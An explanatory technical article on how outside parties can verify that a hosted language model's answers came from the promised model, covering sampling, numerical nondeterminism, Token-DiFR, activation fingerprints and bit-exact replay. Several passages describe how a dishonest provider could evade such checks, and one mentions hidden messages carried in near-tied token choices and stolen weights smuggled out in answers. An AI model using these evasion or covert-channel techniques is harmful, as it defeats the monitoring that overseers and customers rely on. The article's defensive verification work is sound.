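# Verifying the inference of closed-weights AI models: why checks that need the weights cannot serve outside parties, and what can

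## What it means to verify an AI model's answer

Inference verification means checking that an answer attributed to an AI model came from that model, run as promised. Inference is running a trained model on an input to produce an output. Most people reach large language models through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sends back text. Nothing in the text proves which model produced it, so a customer who pays for one model may never notice receiving answers from a cheaper one, and a regulator who examined one version cannot directly see which version is in service. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial services as black boxes whose users must trust the provider to run the model correctly and report their usage honestly.

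### From prompt to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model consists of an architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and weights (numbers set during training, often billions of them). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A small separate procedure, the sampler, uses the logits to pick one token and appends it to the sequence, then the process repeats.

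Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with a vocabulary of four tokens. It gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking for clarification and −1.0 to denying the request. The sampler divides each score z by a setting, the temperature T, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax formula:

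p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, the four tokens have probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The highest-scoring token's probability rises to 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. When the temperature is set to exactly zero, most software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

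At higher temperatures the sampler draws tokens at random, using numbers from a pseudo-random number generator. The generator is a deterministic program, and its starting value, the seed, fixes every number it will produce. In the toy example, the first token covers the range from 0 to 0.637 and the second, "escalate", covers the range from there to 0.839. If the generator produces 0.70, the sampler selects "escalate", and it will do so on every run with the same seed and the same probabilities. Most modern serving programs, including the open-source vLLM, get the same distribution by a different method. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program adds seeded noise, scaled by the temperature, to every logit and takes the token with the highest total. With either method, anyone who knows the logits, the settings and the seed can work out which token the sampler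 had to choose.

Writing an answer is slow because each token depends on the one before. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that every new token usually takes a separate pass through the model, although the server stores intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid repeating work. Once the text is finished, the model can process all its tokens together in one pass and yield the logits at every position. Engineers call this prefill, because a server does the same thing with a prompt before it starts on the answer. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of token-by-token generation. Someone who has the weights can therefore check an answer in much less computing time than it took to produce.

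### Why the same run can give different answers

The same model and prompt can give different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

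This happens because a processor stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for 1230 + 4 + 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds to 1230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

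A single pass through a language model contains a vast number of such sums. Small programs called kernels compute them on graphics processors (GPUs), dividing each sum into parts and combining the parts. How they divide it depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server is handling together. A busy server forms larger batches, so it uses different kernels or splits the work differently, which changes the rounding. The result looks random to the user, though each step on the server is deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation in ordinary inference does not come from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a popular explanation. When a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical bit for bit.

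Cankaya (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a wider set of tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Outputs matched bit for bit once the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were all fixed. The only source of true randomness was a race condition in certain kernels for integer-compressed weights. Cankaya also found that the other requests in a batch affected the output only through their number, never through their content.

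These rounding errors are tiny and alter the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. But the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the answers can then diverge. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server led to different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The effect is larger for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens when the batch size and the number and type of GPUs changed.

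Hardware is harder to control than load. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU with the vendor's standard routines. None of the seven gave exactly the same result on all three. The routines use different kernels on each chip, and the chips' specialised matrix units round in ways that Nvidia does not document.

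Engineers can now remove much of this variation, and the resulting slowdown has shrunk quickly. In Thinking Machines Lab's first demonstration, kernels whose results do not depend on the batch made all 1,000 answers identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Xin and colleagues have since cut the delay per token to 1.04–1.17 times that of a normal server, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports negligible overhead for its own version during generation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). These methods give identical results within one fixed deployment. Cooper and colleagues extended exact agreement across GPU types, though only for the model's matrix multiplications. Cankaya's alternative leaves the server's kernels unchanged. The provider records the batch size, one extra integer per pass, and the verifier reproduces the rounding, if necessary with a program that imitates the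 GPU on an ordinary processor.

If nobody has taken such steps, a verifier must tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya worries that a determined cheat can exploit this tolerance, for instance by sending out hidden messages through the choice between near-tied tokens.

### Weights, specifications and commitments

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weights model, which, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes, lets others reuse, modify or adapt it. The developer of a closed-weights model keeps the weights secret and serves the model through an interface. OpenAI, long an advocate of the closed approach, has also released the open-weights GPT-OSS, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. Openness comes in degrees, since a developer can publish weights and withhold training data, but only the weights matter for checking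 an answer. The strongest models are mostly closed. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported a British government institute's estimate that the most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

Verification also requires a statement of what the provider promised. Karvonen and colleagues call this the specification and define it to cover the architecture and weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed. For a commercial service, it must also include any text the provider places before the user's prompt, because the model treats that text as input too. For example, the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues let a set of test runs cross from one day into the next, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different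 answers on different GPUs only because the date had changed. Given a specification, the verifier has to decide whether the provider followed it, in which case any mismatch is harmless numerical noise, or departed from it.

A developer can promise to use particular weights without revealing them by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes which weights were promised. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer who publishes the hash of a weights file cannot later pass off a different file as the original. Full commitment schemes mix a secret random number into the file before hashing, so that an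 onlooker cannot confirm a guess about the contents by hashing the guess.

A developer can publish a commitment to one model and still answer customers with another, and the published string will look the same. Verification therefore also requires something that ties each answer to the committed weights, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those weights produced the answer and reveals nothing else about them.

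### The claims someone may want checked

The most obvious claim to verify is the name of the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what a provider might substitute for the advertised model: a smaller member of the same family, a compressed copy, a version fine-tuned on other data, or a model from a different developer. The main motive is cost, since a model with 70 billion weights needs far less hardware than one with 405 billion. A provider may also divert requests to another model because the advertised one is overloaded. In both cases the customer is misinformed, and a researcher who publishes results under the advertised model's name has misattributed them.

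Precision is a separate claim, because the provider can serve the right model in a cheaper form. Quantization stores the weights, or computes with them, using fewer bits. The 13 billion weights of Llama 2-13B take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about a quarter of that at 4 bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats selling a 4-bit model in place of the 16-bit reference as the form of same-weights cheating that matters for cost. The compressed model keeps most of its abilities, so the change is attractive to a provider and hard for a customer to notice.

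A provider's hidden prompt can change a model's tone, its refusals or the products it recommends without changing the weights. Hidden prompts also complicate every other check. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that several existing tests compare a service with the claimed model in one reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes its deployment can look like one that has swapped the model.

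Some customers care more about whether their model has changed than about which model it is. A hospital or bank that validated a system in March wants the same system in April. Regulators and safety evaluators have a stricter requirement, that the model now serving the public is the one that went through the safety tests. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization or fine-tuning might unintentionally alter a model's safety, so a test result for one version may not hold for a closely related one. Governments may one day want to verify more. Cankaya considers an agreement between rival states to restrain AI development, under which each would need to confirm that the other's machines ran the declared computation and nothing else.

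The last thing to verify is the bill. Providers usually charge by the token and count the tokens themselves, and customers cannot check the count when a model's lengthy reasoning is hidden from them. Guo and colleagues try to detect overbilling as well as model substitution and quantization. A correct token count is not evidence that the provider ran the correct model, or vice versa.

How hard it is to verify a model's answer depends mostly on who has the weights. A provider checking its own servers, perhaps for bugs that degrade answers unnoticed, already has them. A user of an open model on someone else's machines can download a copy and compare. A customer, auditor or government facing a closed model has no copy of the weights and cannot use many of the published techniques. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes that these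 techniques assume privileged access that hosted services do not give. Karvonen and colleagues state the same limit for their method, Token-DiFR, which feeds an answer back through a trusted copy of the model. Providers can use it, as can users of open models, but outside parties cannot use it to verify a closed model.

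## Replaying an answer with the model's weights

Replay means feeding a recorded prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results with what the provider returned. In Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, it takes five steps:

1. The provider or the user records the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and answer together through the trusted copy in one prefill pass, which yields the logits at every position. **This step needs the weights.**
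3. From the logits, settings and seed, the verifier works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, and scores the provider's token by how far it fell short.
4. The verifier averages the scores over a batch of tokens, which may come from one answer or from many.
5. The verifier compares the average with a threshold calibrated on honest runs. **Producing those runs also needs the weights.**

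At each position, the verifier gives the trusted copy the provider's earlier tokens as context instead of generating a separate answer. If two tokens are nearly tied and the copy picks the other one, this causes one mismatch and the comparison resumes at the next token. Two separately generated answers would diverge from that point on, as the Feynman answers did. An auditor can replay any logged answer later, provided that the log includes the seed.

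### How Token-DiFR scores a token

Token-DiFR relies on Gumbel-Max sampling, the noise-adding procedure that vLLM uses. For each token i in the vocabulary, the sampler takes a random number u_i between 0 and 1 from the seeded generator and turns it into a noise value, g_i = −log(−log u_i). Given the token's logit ℓ_i and the temperature T, its total is:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Since the seed fixes the noise, the verifier can compute the same totals from its own logits and find the highest. It gives the provider's token, c, this score:

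d = max_i z_i − z_c

The score, called the post-Gumbel logit difference, is zero when the verifier would have picked the provider's token. Otherwise it is the margin by which that token fell short of the verifier's choice.

Suppose that the temperature is 1 and that three tokens could continue a sentence about the weather:

| Candidate | Verifier's logit | Seeded noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
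| sunny | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| warm | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| windy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The verifier picks "warm". If the provider returned "sunny", that token scored 0.1 lower, a difference that rounding could explain. When Cooper and colleagues ran models at ordinary 16-bit precision on different GPUs, the gap between the two highest logits typically changed by about 0.06. If the provider returned "windy", that token scored 2.2 lower, about 35 times that typical change.

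A verifier who did not know the seed would have no reason to object to "windy", because its softmax probability is 5% and such tokens are sampled often. Replaying the randomness can show that "windy" was the wrong token, which is its main advantage over tests that look only at the distribution of a service's answers.

Even so, one token with a large gap is weak evidence of cheating. The verifier has to decide whether the provider followed the specification and the gaps come from rounding, or the provider ran something else. Large gaps occur in both cases, but at different rates. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9. With the weights cut to 4 bits, about one in 1,000 had a gap above 2.7. A gap above 2.2 is therefore at least ten times as common with the 4-bit copy, but an honest provider who serves millions of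 tokens will also produce some.

Rare large gaps can also distort an average. A gap can even be infinite. Samplers usually discard the least likely tokens before drawing, and rounding can push a token across the cut-off, so the provider may draw a token that the verifier's copy has discarded. Token-DiFR therefore clips the scores, replacing any above a cap with the cap itself. Karvonen and colleagues set the cap at a high percentile of the scores in honest runs. The 99.9th percentile worked well for detecting quantization, and the 99.999th was better for rare software bugs, where the few extreme scores are the evidence. A well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

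### What Token-DiFR detects

The experiments covered three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each ran in nine configurations, with about a million output tokens per configuration. The reference configuration used 16-bit precision on Nvidia's H200 GPU. Four honest variations used an older GPU (the A100), split the model across four GPUs, did both, or replaced vLLM with HuggingFace's inference program. The other four each broke the specification in one way: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache (the intermediate results the server keeps from earlier tokens), a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a wrong seed.

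Karvonen and colleagues used half the data to calibrate a detector for each violation and the other half to test it. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the dishonest configuration scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The largest model was the hardest case:

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
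|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Just 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, exposed 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting the compressed cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, depending on the model. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would falsely flag many honest providers. With false alarms held below 1%, the score for 4-bit weights on this model falls to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1 at 1,000 tokens.

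Detection takes this many tokens because a 4-bit copy of a model mostly writes the same tokens as the original. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens usually matched the verifier's pick, although for the largest model the rate fell to 97% on a single A100 and 95% with HuggingFace's program. The 4-bit copies still matched on 92–93% of tokens. Even with the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% matched, because at most positions one token is so much more likely than the others that the sampling noise doesn't change the choice. The evidence therefore comes from a small minority of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, the average gap was about 0.04 and the spread from token to token was about 0.21. Averaging over 300 tokens shrinks that spread to about 0.012, small enough to distinguish 0.04 from the near-zero average of an honest run.

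A verifier who lacks the seed can instead use cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the trusted copy assigns to the provider's tokens. This also needs the weights, at the same prefill step, and it takes roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect quantization. More seriously, a 4-bit model tends to produce slightly more surprising text, and a provider can cancel that out by lowering the temperature a little. When Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature this way, detectors based on cross-entropy did hardly better than chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

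At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so the verifier needs no seed. The provider's token should have the highest logit. But a provider who knows that the verifier checks only temperature-zero answers could serve the proper model for those and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

### Where the threshold goes wrong

The threshold depends on which runs count as honest, which is partly a matter of judgement. This choice hardly mattered for the two smaller models, because all the honest variations gave similar scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching to HuggingFace's program produced gaps about as large as those from compressing the cache. Karvonen and colleagues judged these gaps too large to be noise and left those runs out of their main analysis of that model. When they included them, they could no longer easily tell an 8-bit cache from an honest run. A verifier who wants to accept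 every reasonable way of running a model therefore has to accept some violations too. The verifier can address this by matching the provider's GPU type and software. With matched set-ups, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest violations on the largest model.

The detector is clearly weakest at catching small temperature changes. In the table, 10,000 tokens give an AUC of only 0.769 for a temperature of 1.1, and with false alarms held below 1% the detector is no better than guessing. A slightly higher temperature rarely changes which token is chosen, and when it does, the margin between the two tokens is usually small. Cross-entropy does better because a higher temperature makes the text more surprising on average. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such detectors side by side, which takes almost no extra computation once the verifier has the logits.

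They also simulated a bug in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and chose at random between the two most likely candidates. On the largest model, the average score did not reveal the bug, but a version that kept only the most extreme 0.01% of scores detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces those it rejects. When done correctly, this does not change the probabilities of the large model's answers, but it does change how the sampler uses its random numbers. They sketch an extension in which the server logs whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token drawn after all the proposals had passed. The verifier would then need the weights of both models for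 the prefill step. Speculative decoding has many variants, and each would need its own version of the check.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Tokens are a coarse signal because the provider and verifier can pick the same one even if their calculations don't agree closely. A second family of methods compares activations, the numbers the model passes from layer to layer to compute the logits. The provider has to save some of these while generating the answer and send them with it.

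In Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues compress activations with a random projection. The activation at one position is a list a of D numbers, with D at least 4,096 in modern language models. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has D columns and, in the main experiments, between 2 and 32 rows. The provider sends the short list f = Pa. The verifier runs the text through the trusted copy of the model to compute its own activation â, then measures the distance between Pa and Pâ. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart will mostly stay far apart after compression. **The verifier needs the weights to compute â**, and the remaining steps are simple arithmetic.

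With this extra information, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting the 8-bit cache takes 16 to 20 tokens on the largest model. The method doesn't need the sampling seed, because it ignores how the sampler chose each token. When both sides used the same type of GPU, detecting the compressed cache required an average of less than half a byte of extra data per token.

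*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest activations instead of projecting all of them. Changes in rounding affect large values less, whereas small values are often left over when two large numbers nearly cancel, so adding in a different order can change them completely. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last layer and finds a polynomial that passes through all of them, using each value's position in the list of activations as its x-coordinate. The calculation uses whole-number remainders to avoid further rounding. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take 256 bytes, and the divisor used for the remainders takes two more. The full activations for the same 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes.

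To check the proof, the verifier recomputes the last layer, finds the 128 largest values in its own result, and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. The algorithm takes the recomputed layer as its input, so **the verifier needs the weights before it can start**. A computer stores each value in two main parts, an exponent that sets its rough size and a mantissa that holds the digits. The verifier rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the rest differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

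Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and swapping the model produced at least 125. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at these same error statistics, so the result shows that the groups were far apart in this data, but not how often the check would fail on new data. They also acknowledge that 8-bit computation is hard to tell from 16-bit, that slight fine-tuning or small prompt changes may go undetected, and that a malicious customer could search for prompts with unusually large rounding errors to make an honest provider fail.

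### Consistent with a model, but not written by it

Activation fingerprints have a more basic weakness. A model produces activations for any text it processes, including text it did not generate. If someone runs a newspaper article through Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the model produces genuine activations for it. A matching fingerprint therefore shows that the provider ran the text through the right model, but not that the model generated it.

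A provider can save money by writing the answer with a small model, running the finished text once through the large one, and sending the large model's activations as proof. The large model then does only a prefill pass, which is several times cheaper than generating the tokens one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues overlook this saving when they argue that forging a fingerprint costs as much as honest computation because the cheat must run the correct model anyway. Ong and colleagues concede that TOPLOC cannot detect this kind of cheating.

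The remedy is to check the tokens as well. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks of untrusted computers, describes the same attack. Its verifiers, who again need the weights, compute the next token from the recomputed last layer and compare it with the token in the answer. A small model's tokens will differ from the large model's at many positions. When the sampler draws at random, this comparison works only if the verifier can reproduce the draw. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining their two methods for critical uses, with Activation-DiFR to verify the calculation and Token-DiFR to verify the choice of tokens.

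*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) proposes a different method, from Inference.net, a company whose network lets any GPU owner serve models for pay. For each token, the operator returns the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, which most serving programs already compute. The verifier picks ten random positions in the answer and uses the weights to recompute the log-probabilities there. It pools each side's values for the candidates that appear on both its own list and the operator's, then compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which converts the largest gap between their cumulative distributions into a p-value. The operator passes if the p-value is at least 0.95.

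This threshold is unusual because two independent samples from the same distribution would fall short of it 95% of the time. It works here because an honest operator's numbers are nearly identical to the verifier's. In Singh's tests with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, honest operators scored above 0.999, an 8-bit version scored about 0.150, and a 1-billion-weight model scored about 0.006.

The LOGIC test, as Singh describes it, compares lists of probabilities without checking that the chosen token is a likely draw from them. It will catch an operator who writes the answer with a smaller model and reports that model's probabilities. If the operator instead runs the finished text through the right model once and reports those probabilities, the answer should pass. Singh therefore seems to overstate LOGIC's resistance to operators who process the prompt with the right model and write the answer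 with a smaller one. TOPLOC's proofs cover the generated tokens, contrary to Singh's criticism that TOPLOC checks only the prompt.

### Reproducing every bit

All the methods so far allow for some rounding error, and a careful provider can cheat without exceeding that allowance. If the verifier could reproduce the provider's rounding exactly, it would need no threshold, because a single differing bit would count as a failure. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for settling disputes about AI outputs by rerunning the model, depends on exact reproduction. If honest runs could differ even slightly, the judges could not tell honest disagreement from dishonesty.

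A provider can make its computation reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size and redoes any that don't match. The server does this extra work only for customers who ask for it. When one request in eleven did, the server ran within 3% of its normal speed. *Vosti* (2026) adds formal proofs that a request's logits do not depend on how the server batches it. The proofs apply to a fixed model and deployment, so a verifier would need the same set-up.

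Agreement across GPU types is harder. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems on the A100, L40S and H100, always choosing the most likely token. Depending on the model and problem set, between 31% and 100% of problems got a different answer on at least one of the three GPUs. Higher precision makes this rarer, but no level of precision rules it out. About 1% of token choices are within 0.1 of a tie and about one in 10,000 are within 0.001, so reducing the noise tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens about tenfold. Cooper and colleagues also wrote their own kernels, which add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. With these kernels, every answer agreed across the three GPUs except for one problem in one of the twelve combinations of model and problem set.

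That result is good enough for comparing text, but not for comparing logits bit for bit. The new kernels don't cover the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, and the H100 still rounds differently there. Its logits were identical to those of the other GPUs at only about 10% of positions.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding. Adding integers gives the same sum in any order, and a language model run this way produced logits with the same hash on ARM and x86-64 processors. The speed tests compare the program only with its own slow reference version, so it is unclear how its speed compares with an ordinary server's. A provider would also have to serve the integer version of its model.

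The other approach imitates the provider's system without changing it. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the chip behavior that has to be imitated. If the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) is multiplied item by item by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and the results are added, the two large products cancel and the true answer is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020, while an L40S returns 0. To find out how each chip adds, the researchers gave it huge numbers that cancel, alongside tiny ones. Whether the tiny ones survive shows which numbers the chip combines first. The researchers used such tests to write a program for ordinary processors that perfectly reproduced large matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia GPU.

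Nvidia's closed software library decides how to split each multiplication. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, reverse-engineered its rules and wrote open replacements that match its results bit for bit on the H100 and the newer GB200 and GB300, except for one bug they found in the library.

Cankaya combined such pieces into an emulator for a whole language model. It imitates the chip's rounding, the library's choice of kernels and GPUs' approximations of functions such as exponentials. For one of these functions, Cankaya made a four-gigabyte table of the hardware's output for every possible 32-bit input. In a test on Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, the emulator reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in an attention block. It also matched the other main kind of block on four types of GPU.

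The provider has to record everything that affects its rounding, from the type of GPU to the batch size. With the emulator, the verifier doesn't need the same hardware, but it does need **the exact weights, in the format deployed**. The provider can also store a hash of one activation from late in the calculation. The verifier then recomputes that activation and compares the hashes. Because every earlier step feeds into the activation, a match is strong evidence that those steps match too.

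Emulation is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. If a fraction p of the provider's records are false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking a sample of 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The computing power needed depends on the size of the sample and the length of the texts, not on how much the provider serves in total. Cankaya estimates that checking would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors running continuously.

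The 96% figure assumes that the 3,200 records are independent draws. In Cankaya's example, they come from 50 batches of 64. If a provider cheated on one whole batch in every 1,000, the verifier would have only 50 independent draws and about a 5% chance of detecting it. The verifier would do better to pick single records from many different batches, if it can recompute one without the rest. Cankaya found that only the number of other requests in a batch matters, which suggests that it can.

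The emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, whereas most of the strongest models use only some of theirs. Cankaya inspected the code of one of these models and found no kind of calculation that the emulator lacks, but has not extended the emulator to handle them. The emulator also covers only Nvidia chips, and on the H100 the library sometimes uses undocumented kernels for texts shorter than about 250 tokens. Kernels whose results do not depend on the batch size make replay easier, because the provider no longer has to record the batch size. But with these kernels, the verifier can no longer tell from the output whether the server was also processing undeclared requests.

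## Who can already use replay: providers, licensing developers and users of open models

Providers and users of open models can use replay, and so can the developer of a closed model who wants to check another company that serves it. How much anyone else can rely on a passed check differs a good deal between these cases.

### A provider checking its own servers

The provider replays a random sample of its live traffic on a separate server that runs a reference copy of the model. If the sample passes, the provider's engineers know that those customers received what the reference copy would have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving this server its own hardware and software, so engineers can build it for reliability without slowing down the servers that answer customers. The same monitoring can also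 help catch an intruder who smuggles out stolen weights inside ordinary answers.

Honest providers have reason to do this, because serving faults are hard to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and early September 2025 and took the company weeks to find. One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

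The other two faults appeared in late August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so a few people who asked questions in English got answers with a Thai or Chinese word in the middle. A change to the sampling code exposed the other fault, an error in the TPU compiler. The sampler used a fast, approximate routine to find the most likely tokens before drawing one. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned the wrong candidates and could leave out the most likely token.

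Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users were complaining, but the symptoms differed across platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations.

Replay looks well suited to faults like these. It scores the tokens the customer received, and a wrong token counts against the server even if the rest of the answer recovers from it. The compiler error came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer who sent the same prompt again might have got a good answer. A program can make the comparison without anyone reading the conversation, although the provider must store the text until then. Karvonen and colleagues, one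 of whom works at Anthropic, cite the incident as a reason for developing their methods. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of the live service and better debugging tools, but its list of remedies does not mention replay.

If the trusted copy had used the same sampling code and compiler as the live server, it could have made the same mistake, and the comparison would have missed it. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it could replay answers from TPUs on one of those, but the extra rounding noise would hide small departures from the specification. A careful provider would want both a matched copy, to detect small changes, and an independent one, to detect errors that the matched copy shares with the live server.

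Averaging scores over all traffic can also hide a rare fault. Suppose that a misrouted answer scored as badly as one from the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average gap of 0.04 per token. If 0.8% of answers had this fault, the overall average would rise by only about 0.0003. Testing each answer separately doesn't solve this, because a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag more good answers than bad ones. The provider can do better by averaging the scores for each server, since it knows which machine produced each answer.

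### Users checking a host of an open model

A user of an open model can replay temperature-zero answers without cooperation from the developer or host. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B.

They first ran the model themselves at 16 bits, at 8 bits, with an 8-bit cache and at 4 bits. Each version answered the same 2,000 prompts with up to 500 tokens, and they replayed all the answers through the 16-bit copy to get an average score for each version. They then sent the same prompts to the five hosts, collected about half a million tokens from each, and compared each host's average score with those of the four versions.

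Groq landed between the 16-bit version and the one with the 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-16-bit service it advertises. SiliconFlow, which advertises an 8-bit service, landed near the 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the reference.

That does not show these three were cheating, or even that their answers were worse. Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older chat template (the rules that turn a conversation into a single sequence of tokens), with an older standard prompt at the start, so their copies of the model received slightly different input from the verifier's. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the divergence, but did not try to separate it from other causes. Replaying the answers with the older template would have tested this directly.

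Templates are also getting harder to reproduce. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model's template is a program instead of the usual fill-in text, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

Buying the answers costs little. Most of the hosts that Willison (2026) found on the marketplace OpenRouter, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so half a million would cost $7.50. Running the trusted copy is harder. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, whereas the K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, nearly a hundred times as much. Few customers own machines that can run K3. The rest can rely on somebody else's test if they trust the tester, and because the weights are public, anyone with the hardware who doubts the result can repeat the test.

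### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature-zero tests are good at finding honest mistakes, such as a wrong template. They are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, most of which uses random sampling, because a dishonest host can run the correct model only for the tests.

An honest host's software may also handle temperature-zero requests differently from others, so engineers can fix or break one path through the sampling code without noticing what happens on another. In December 2024, for example, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and it deployed a workaround for that case.

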